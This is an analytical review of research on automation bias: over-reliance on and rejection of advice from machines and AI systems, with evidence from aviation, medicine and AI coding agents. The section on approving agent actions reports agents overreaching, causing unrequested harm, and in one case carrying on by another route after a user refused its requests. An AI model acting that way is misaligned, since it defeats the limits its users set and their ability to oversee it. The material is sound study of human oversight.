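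Even those rates include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had no correct answer to switch from. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, the rates among people whose first answer was right would be about 10 percent for cadets and 35 percent for the public. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

The difficulty of the task may have contributed too. In practice, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public only 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer. However, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so skill may not explain the gap between the groups.

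Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in AI and military decisions helped them. That is possible, but the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before chatbots became common. West Point students also differ from other young people in ways unrelated to training.

Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI adviser than for a human one. Testing mattered more to cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested.

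A one-line recommendation gives people little basis for judging an adviser, whereas an AI system can argue for its answer in a conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them and could change their answers. The advice usually came in a conversation of up to five minutes. Some people had an AI adviser that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong or was right half the time.

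When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 21 percent of the time and the always-right one 67 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38 percent.

Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the 48 percent figure would probably be lower for easier ones. In an earlier test, people choosing between two options got only 47 percent right. The first two experiments also measured persuasion on the question each person had been least sure about. The effect of feedback is the more useful result, because it shows that people don't reliably learn to distrust a bad adviser if they never find out when it was wrong. This may happen in much real work, such as when a doctor diagnoses a patient who then moves to another hospital.

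In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time. The AI may have argued better, so this does not necessarily mean that people trust machines more than other people. Conversing with an AI adviser was also much more persuasive than just being told its answer. Better arguments could explain why AI had a clear advantage here but not in the aircraft experiment.

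### When people can't recognize the mistake

Some people accept wrong advice because they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial that can't fully separate this lack of knowledge from over-reliance. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors.

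Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

But the comparison group had correct advice, and the trial did not report how doctors would have scored alone, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how much harm the bad advice did. Suppose a doctor would score 75 percent on a case without help, 90 percent with good advice and 60 percent with bad advice. The trial would show a gap of 30 points, but only 15 of them would be harm from the bad advice. The other 15 would be the benefit of good advice. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70 percent of doctors in each group consulted the advice.

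*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much difficulty matters. In its experiment, 2,784 online workers each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether the figure an AI system had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

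Workers caught 82 percent of errors involving wrong digits and about 77 percent of those involving figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that took knowledge of emissions reporting rules to spot. If over-reliance were the whole explanation, the kind of error should have mattered much less.

Workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57 percent, and accepting every figure 43 percent. Workers did not first answer on their own, and no group did the task without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made workers less accurate.

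It does show that effort affects what people report. Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They flagged fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same or slightly better. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference.

Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. They had taken a survey about their attitudes a week earlier, so their performance could not have influenced their answers. But fewer than half of the workers took the survey, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables.

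The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how workers judged the next seven. Beck and colleagues don't mention telling workers whether their answers were right, so those who missed the early errors may have had no reason to become suspicious. That would fit the finding that people need feedback to learn when to distrust an AI adviser.

Research reviews also suggest that difficulty and over-reliance are connected. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that over-reliance depends on several things besides trust, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard it is to check the machine's answer. They also found that explanations often fail to prevent over-reliance.

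Romeo and Conti excluded preprints and conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. They also selected studies on automation bias or over-reliance, so the review can't show whether over-reliance is more common than under-reliance.

Most of the AI experiments described here test commission errors, in which people accept a wrong answer, so there is less evidence about omission errors with modern AI. The aircraft experiment, for example, could not test what happens when an AI system fails to raise a warning, because people who received no advice could not revise their answers.

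### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, a form of under-use, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even though it did better than humans did. Later experiments found the opposite tendency, called algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm.

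Rejecting correct information from a machine can be as dangerous as accepting wrong information. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Their own experiment is weaker evidence of aversion. They report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so people would have failed to follow correct advice around 90 percent of the time. The figure seems to include everyone whose first answer already matched the advice, even though they had no reason to switch.

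Ignoring the advice would also have been sensible in that experiment, because the advice was right only half the time, making it no more useful than a coin toss. Participants did not know this, but they can't have lost much by keeping their own answers.

The doctors who used CORA provide better evidence, because the researchers counted only cases where the doctor had been wrong and the AI was right. The doctor did not adopt the correct answer in 61 of these 171 cases (36 percent), almost the same as the 35 percent of cases in which doctors gave way to wrong advice. The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but often made both errors.

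Whether people over-rely on AI may also depend on what its advice implies. The title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of 373 people, describes a case where people wrongly reject AI advice. Perhaps people demand more evidence to accuse someone than to clear them. If so, the same person could over-rely on a system in one task and under-use it in another, and a single questionnaire about trust in AI would predict neither very well.

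### Do people with AI do better than either alone?

People with AI usually do better than people without it, but often no better than the AI alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also worse when people chose between options than when they created something.

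Medical trials show a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did improve, whether they saw the AI's opinion first or gave their own first. Even so, doctors working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

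The figures from the CORA experiment help explain why. The table compares the doctors' results with those they would have achieved under other strategies.

| Strategy | Right answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 71% |
| Doctors deciding when to follow the AI | 608 | 83% |
| Always following the AI | 644 | 88% |
| Following the AI only when it corrects a mistake | 692 | 94% |

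The last row shows that the doctors and the AI often made different mistakes, so each could have corrected some of the other's. To benefit fully, the doctors would have had to recognize who was right whenever they and the AI disagreed. By sticking to their own answers, they avoided 31 of the AI's errors but missed 61 chances to correct their own. They would have given more right answers in this experiment by accepting all of the AI's advice, including the wrong advice.

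This calculation gives every mistake the same weight, and the questions came from medical exams. In a clinic, a doctor has a better chance of spotting the AI's mistakes because they can examine the patient and ask about symptoms that nobody typed into the system.

The value of doctors' review also depends on how accurate the AI is. In this experiment, CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a language model well behind the best current systems. If a newer system got only 2 percent of these questions wrong, or about 15 of the 736, doctors who caught every mistake would add two percentage points of accuracy, but they would lose that gain if they also rejected 15 correct answers. Their review would then be worth having only if they could pick out the AI's rare mistakes very precisely, or if those mistakes were much more harmful than the doctors' own.

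## What changes when the machine is a modern AI system?

The biggest change is that people often have nothing independent to check an AI system against. A pilot who doubts an autopilot can look at the altimeter, but someone who asks a language model whether two medicines are safe together may have no other information than the model's answer. Much of the older research still applies, but some of it depended on conditions that AI changes.

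### Checking without a gauge

Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and Manzey's life-support operators could open every reading they needed. If a person using a language model has no contrary information to consult, following its wrong answer isn't a commission error, though it may do just as much harm. The person could research the question, but that might take as long as answering it without AI.

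*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that the effort of checking AI output helps explain where AI improves doctors' work. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This may be why access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses in the 2024 trial. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

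Users can also be unaware of how often a system is wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors may have noticed the false alerts, but they saw one patient at a time and had no count of the cases the model missed.

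### Uneven errors and fluent reasons

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) contrasts autopilots with AI assistants. An autopilot follows rules written by its developers and typically hands control back when conditions exceed its limits. AI assistants help with judgements that only experts used to make. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because older machines can also fail without the crew noticing, as the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver did. But a language model's failures are harder to predict. It may do one task well and fail at another that looks similar, whereas a crew can learn an autopilot's main failures from a manual.

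*Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 commentary by Macnamara, cites a test of three language models that judged the quality of medical studies. The models were right up to 93 percent of the time on some questions, such as whether researchers had kept track of all their patients, but only 67 to 70 percent of the time on whether the groups had otherwise received similar care. Newer models may do better on both, but a single accuracy figure would still hide such differences.

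These differences affect when a person should defer to the machine. In a hypothetical example, an AI system is right in 99 percent of routine cases and 60 percent of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual. Its user is right in 80 percent of both. Over 1,000 cases, the user would get 800 right alone, 951 by always following the AI, and 971 by following it only in routine cases. Always deferring is better than working alone, but the user can do better still if they can recognize unusual cases.

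The AI's stated reasons may not help people recognize a mistake. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, point out that the reasoning a model writes often doesn't match how it reached its answer, so reading it doesn't provide an independent check. Macnamara suggests in a commentary that people may be especially prone to over-rely on AI, but offers this as a research question and presents no new data. The experiments that compared AI advisers with human ones gave mixed results.

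Workload has changed as well. Many people read AI advice one case at a time, unlike the busy participants in the 1993 engine-gauge experiment, but this doesn't fully protect them from the AI's errors. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers whose only task was to examine images. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop resembles the one Alberdi found with an older mammogram aid.

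### What does a human check add?

As with older automation, people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rarer, but still miss fewer in total. The figures below are invented.

| System | Errors per 1,000 answers | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Much better | 20 | 33% | 13 |
| Much better, with no human check | 20 | 0% | 20 |
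| Somewhat better | 50 | 33% | 34 |

With the much better system, uncaught errors fall from 30 per 1,000 answers to about 13, even though the reviewers catch less than half the share of errors they used to. The reviewers now remove about seven errors per 1,000 answers, down from 70.

The last row shows one way the result can reverse. If reviewers catch only 33 percent of errors, the new system's error rate must be below about 4.5 percent to improve on the original result. The improvement also disappears if each remaining error does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as before, which could happen if the new system eliminates mainly trivial mistakes. And if an organization uses the better system for three times as many decisions, about 40 errors will get through instead of 30. That may still be an improvement if people were making those extra decisions badly before.

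As with the doctors' review of CORA's answers, checking helps less if reviewers also reject correct answers. If reviewers of the much better system wrongly changed 1 percent of its correct answers, they would introduce about ten errors while removing about seven.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands on a computer. Many agents ask the user's permission before certain steps, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan's scale. This recreates the conditions of the older experiments, because the user often has other work to do and nearly every request is harmless.

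Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published the most detailed figures. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. The 97 percent figure is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests were probably safe. A plan also gives users more to disagree with, because it affects what they will get.

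In a more informative experiment, Anthropic gave each of 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that judges each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

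The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the research on vigilance, but testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was replacing permission requests with the classifier. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would block harmless ones.

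The results also show that a second check can add little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the classifier alone.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

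#### Approving less, interrupting more

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This can work well when the agent makes a bad edit, but stepping in is too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

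Letting people set their own rules for an AI agent may not help much to prevent overreach. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group decided in advance which actions the agent could take automatically and which needed permission. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in that group, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. These figures exclude the actions participants blocked, so they don't give the approval rate. But the group did block less overreach than people who reviewed the agent's requests without such rules.

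#### When the request explains too little

Sometimes even a careful user can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These reports are rare evidence from real use, but they cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

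Refusing an agent's request may not stop it either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. MCAS on the 737 MAX also resumed after pilots countered it, but the pilots could disconnect the motor it used.

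The volume of material makes close review harder. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and could not deal with 67 percent of them. AI systems that investigate alerts can add pages of reasoning for someone to read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the requests accumulate. The results from Anthropic's testers fit this hypothesis.

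### Do people lose skills by using AI?

In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, so they argued from what was known about skill in general. Mental skills fade faster than physical ones without practice, as the tests of airline pilots suggested, and AI assistants take over mental work. Experts may not notice the loss because their results stay good. A surgeon who operates successfully with AI guidance has little reason to wonder how the operation would have gone without it. Trainees may never develop the skill in the first place.

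Macnamara and colleagues accepted that lost skill would matter little where AI became nearly perfect, but they expected medicine to keep needing human experts because new diseases appear and systems can fail. Macnamara's 2026 commentary repeats the concern about lost skill but adds no measurements.

#### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. It measured how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies without AI. Sánchez reports that the rate was 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

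Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the study had no comparison group that never used AI. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI for certain patients, which would have changed the mix of patients in the procedures done without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

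| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they used it, but neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. The inexperienced group's apparent gain from 31.9 to 36.3 percent almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist did each procedure, as some did very few in the last phase.

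Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The two studies may not disagree, because a moderate loss of skill would fit both results. After AI was introduced, the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland were 31 percent lower (confidence interval 11 to 47 percent lower). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower (confidence interval 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher). Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the Polish finding needs confirmation.

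#### Shorter experiments

Some experiments have found that people perform worse on their own within minutes or weeks of relying on AI. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who directly adopted an AI system's writing reasoned worse without it 20 minutes later than people who had never used it, but those who had to commit to their own position first did not. Twenty minutes is too short for an established skill to fade, so the first group had probably thought less about the subject. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes a month-long study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at spotting misinformation by themselves. That is closer to a loss of skill, but results from one month of use are weak evidence about professionals with years of practice.

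### How much evidence comes from real accidents?

Investigators have studied cockpit automation for decades but have published few detailed reports on accidents in which someone followed wrong advice from a modern AI system. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. A patient's lawyers can name AI in a claim because they suspect it, without having shown that it caused the harm.

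*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review of AI at work, warns that lost skills and weaker oversight could leave workers unprepared when a system fails. The warning is plausible but not based on a count of accidents. The lack of such counts doesn't show that AI is safe, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect rare harms.

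#### The Minab school strike

In the most serious case where officials have reportedly blamed over-reliance on AI, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site.

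Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike on an Iranian school, according to Erfan (2026). Erfan's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is stronger than the reported finding because it names only AI. A French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, relies on the same Bloomberg report, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

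Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so outsiders can't check either account.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied on Maven too much. Newsweek also reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people may have been working at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

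To judge whether people relied on Maven too much, investigators would need to find out what it showed them and what else they could have checked. If every available source had the same outdated record of the site, analysts working without AI might also have chosen that site. If a recent image showed a school and nobody opened it because Maven had recommended the target, the strike would involve the same kind of commission error seen in the simulator experiments.

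## What reduces these errors?

The remedies with the best evidence give people useful information at the moment they decide, such as how likely the machine is to be right in that case. Telling people to be careful and adding a second person have poorer records. Hardly any test has been large enough to detect a drop in accidents, so this table ranks the measures by the effects researchers have been able to show.

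| What the best tests show | Measures |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors by pilots or controllers in simulators | Showing the machine's confidence case by case; showing the data behind its advice |
| Fewer errors by students or online workers | Accountability for accuracy; handing an automated task back now and then; asking for the person's own answer first |
| Better habits or conditions, but no clear fall in errors | Practice with automation failures; crew training; cutting and ranking alarms |
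| Mixed or very small effects | Warnings about automation bias; explanations of AI advice; shorter shifts |
| No reliable benefit | A second person who sees the same advice |
| No direct test | Aircraft certification rules; legal duties of human oversight |

### Showing what the machine knows

In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 flight instructors fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them deal with ice. Half the instructors knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence level. Those who saw the updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

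A pilot can't tell from an aid's overall accuracy when to doubt it. Suppose an aid is right 80 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent of the time when it reports high confidence (two-thirds of cases) and 50 percent when it reports low confidence. The pilot can then save most of the checking for the low-confidence third. Reporting confidence only works if the reports are accurate, and it helps less when people have nothing to add to the aid's judgment. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to an AI system's accuracy, but their decisions with it did not improve.

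Another approach is to show people the data the machine is using. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes tests on 48 people with air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, but after a run of good recommendations, its advice sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants also had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes, which an ordinary radar screen doesn't give. The side view greatly reduced the harm from that first failure and slightly improved routine performance. Each participant could experience a first failure only once, so the first-failure result is based on few decisions.

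The 2001 icing experiment supports this, since errors by the aid did more harm when it recommended an action than when it only showed where the ice was. But a status display leaves the pilot to work out the response, and sometimes there is no time. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision avoidance system was commanding a climb. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system. Following it is the safer policy when pilots have only seconds to act and no better source of information.

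### Fewer alarms, and tasks handed back

Engineers can bring alarm rates far below the flood levels described earlier by cutting nuisance alarms and ranking the rest. Deborah Whalen and colleagues did this on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center, where nurses removed warnings that needed no action and upgraded the ones that did. The team reported in 2014 that audible alarms fell by 89 percent with no rise in harm to patients, but a study of one unit is too small to rule out a rare missed emergency.

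Adding warnings can be a weak remedy. After US regulators linked misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added warnings to keep drivers engaged. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the update included no training, that its instructions were easy to ignore, and that regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

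Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as conditions change. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a simple version with the engine-gauge task. People caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines without automation for ten minutes. When the automation came back, they caught more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

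That experiment temporarily gave people more work. Designers would also like automation to take work away when someone is overloaded, but that requires a reliable measure of load. The brain recordings described earlier are not accurate enough for this. If cockpit automation reassigned tasks at the wrong moment, the crew could lose track of who was doing what.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

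Designers of AI tools can make people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing so in a 2021 experiment with 199 online participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, though they did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking, and who may need the help least, benefited more than others.

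A forced wait always adds time, but answering before seeing the AI's advice did not make the work take longer in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues. Radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful.

People who answer before seeing an AI system's advice can become less willing to accept good advice as well as bad, which can cancel the gain. In an invented example with two possible answers, a person is right 75 percent of the time and an AI system 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 cases, the AI will be wrong and the person right 75 times, and the reverse will happen 225 times. Answering first cuts the share of bad advice the person follows from 60 to 40 percent, which saves 15 right answers. It also cuts the share of good advice they accept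 from 80 to 72 percent, which loses 18. The person makes three more mistakes overall, even though over-reliance has fallen by a third.

Answering first therefore makes the most sense where the AI's errors do more harm than the person's, or where the person needs to keep a skill. Even then, it doesn't always stop people from accepting the AI's errors. The doctors who used CORA always answered first, and they still gave up 35 percent of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

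### Do explanations help?

Explanations of an AI's advice add little to task performance on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people choosing between set answers. Most of the explanations showed which features of a case had influenced the AI, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed its answer.

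People with AI advice and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Nearly all of that came from the advice. Compared with people who had the advice alone, the gain was 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores typically vary by 15 percentage points from person to person, that is a gain of between one and one and a half points. Weaker studies also reported larger gains:

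| Risk of bias in the study | Gain from adding an explanation |
|---|---|
| High | 0.28 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| Low | 0.05, not statistically significant |

Explanations could slightly improve average accuracy and still increase over-reliance, if they lead people to follow both more good advice and more bad advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined following good advice and following bad advice separately. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI system's answer, which was right half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation.

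People who found the AI more transparent more often abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but they also corrected more of their own mistakes. Two opposing effects seem to explain why they abandoned more right answers. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent followed less bad advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible. Both were associated with following more bad advice, and this effect was larger.

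The experiment by Matschak and colleagues is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears. They controlled who saw an explanation but not who found the AI transparent, and someone who already liked the AI might both call it transparent and follow its advice. The correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200 people.

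So the two sets of results are compatible. Explanations of this kind probably help accuracy a little, but they are not a dependable way to stop over-reliance. The controllers' side view let them see the second aircraft for themselves, whereas an explanation of why an AI system chose an answer may contain nothing that could prove the answer wrong.

### Practice, warnings and accountability

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested practice with real failures on the simulated life-support system used in the experiments on wrong diagnoses. They told all 24 engineering students that the diagnostic aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis than the others did, though still too few. This is good evidence that experiencing failures changes checking more than a warning alone does, but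 the experiment did not establish that those students were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

Training can also teach people how to divide their attention. In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks together while the instructor changes which one matters most. Daniel Gopher and colleagues reported in 1994 that Israeli flight cadets who had ten hours of training on a complex computer game, including practice in managing attention, flew better afterwards than cadets who had none. This is only indirect evidence that such training helps people catch an autopilot's failures, which is a different skill from flying well.

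In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They told different groups among 181 students flying a simulation that they would have to justify their overall performance, their accuracy, their speed, their steering, or nothing. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. An employer who reviews staff mainly on cases closed per hour is making them accountable for speed, which may not reduce the bias.

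The result held only partly for professionals. In the 1998 experiment with the false engine fire, telling pilots they were accountable made no reliable difference, although pilots who felt accountable checked more.

In an experiment that compared students flying alone and in pairs, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Mosier and colleagues (2001) later tested such training on professional crews, along with on-screen prompts to verify the automation, and neither had any effect. Crews of two also made the same kinds of error as single pilots, including phantom memories.

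### Crews, staffing and hours

Besides having a second pilot, airlines use crew resource management, which trains crews to share work, question each other and speak up, which the first officer at Burbank did not do. A 2008 review by Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of this training and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour. Too few studies had measured accidents or incidents to show whether safety improved.

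Dismukes and Berman reported in 2010 that observers on 60 ordinary airline flights had recorded 899 deviations from procedure, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring. All the flights ended safely, which is probably one reason the lapses persist.

Limiting pilots' time on duty may reduce errors. Jeffrey Goode calculated in 2003 that US airline pilots who had been on duty for 13 hours or more accounted for about 1 percent of duty hours but 5 percent of accidents attributed to human factors. Since 2014, US rules have limited passenger airline pilots to between 9 and 14 hours on duty in a standard two-pilot crew, depending on when they start and how many flights they make. Cargo airlines are exempt. Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether the limits worked.

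Two hospital trials provide better tests of shorter shifts, but their results conflict. In a 2004 trial by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues, junior doctors in intensive care made 36 percent more serious errors when their schedule included shifts of at least 24 hours than when it did not. In a larger trial that Landrigan's team published in 2020, doctors in six children's intensive care units made more serious errors without the long shifts, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79. However, each doctor on the new schedule looked after about nine patients instead of seven, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Shorter shifts can reduce fatigue and still increase errors if hospitals don't hire more staff to cover the work.

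### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

Regulators can sometimes remove a problem instead of asking people to catch it. Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare readings from two sensors, activate only once per event, and never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. Pilots also had to practise in a simulator.

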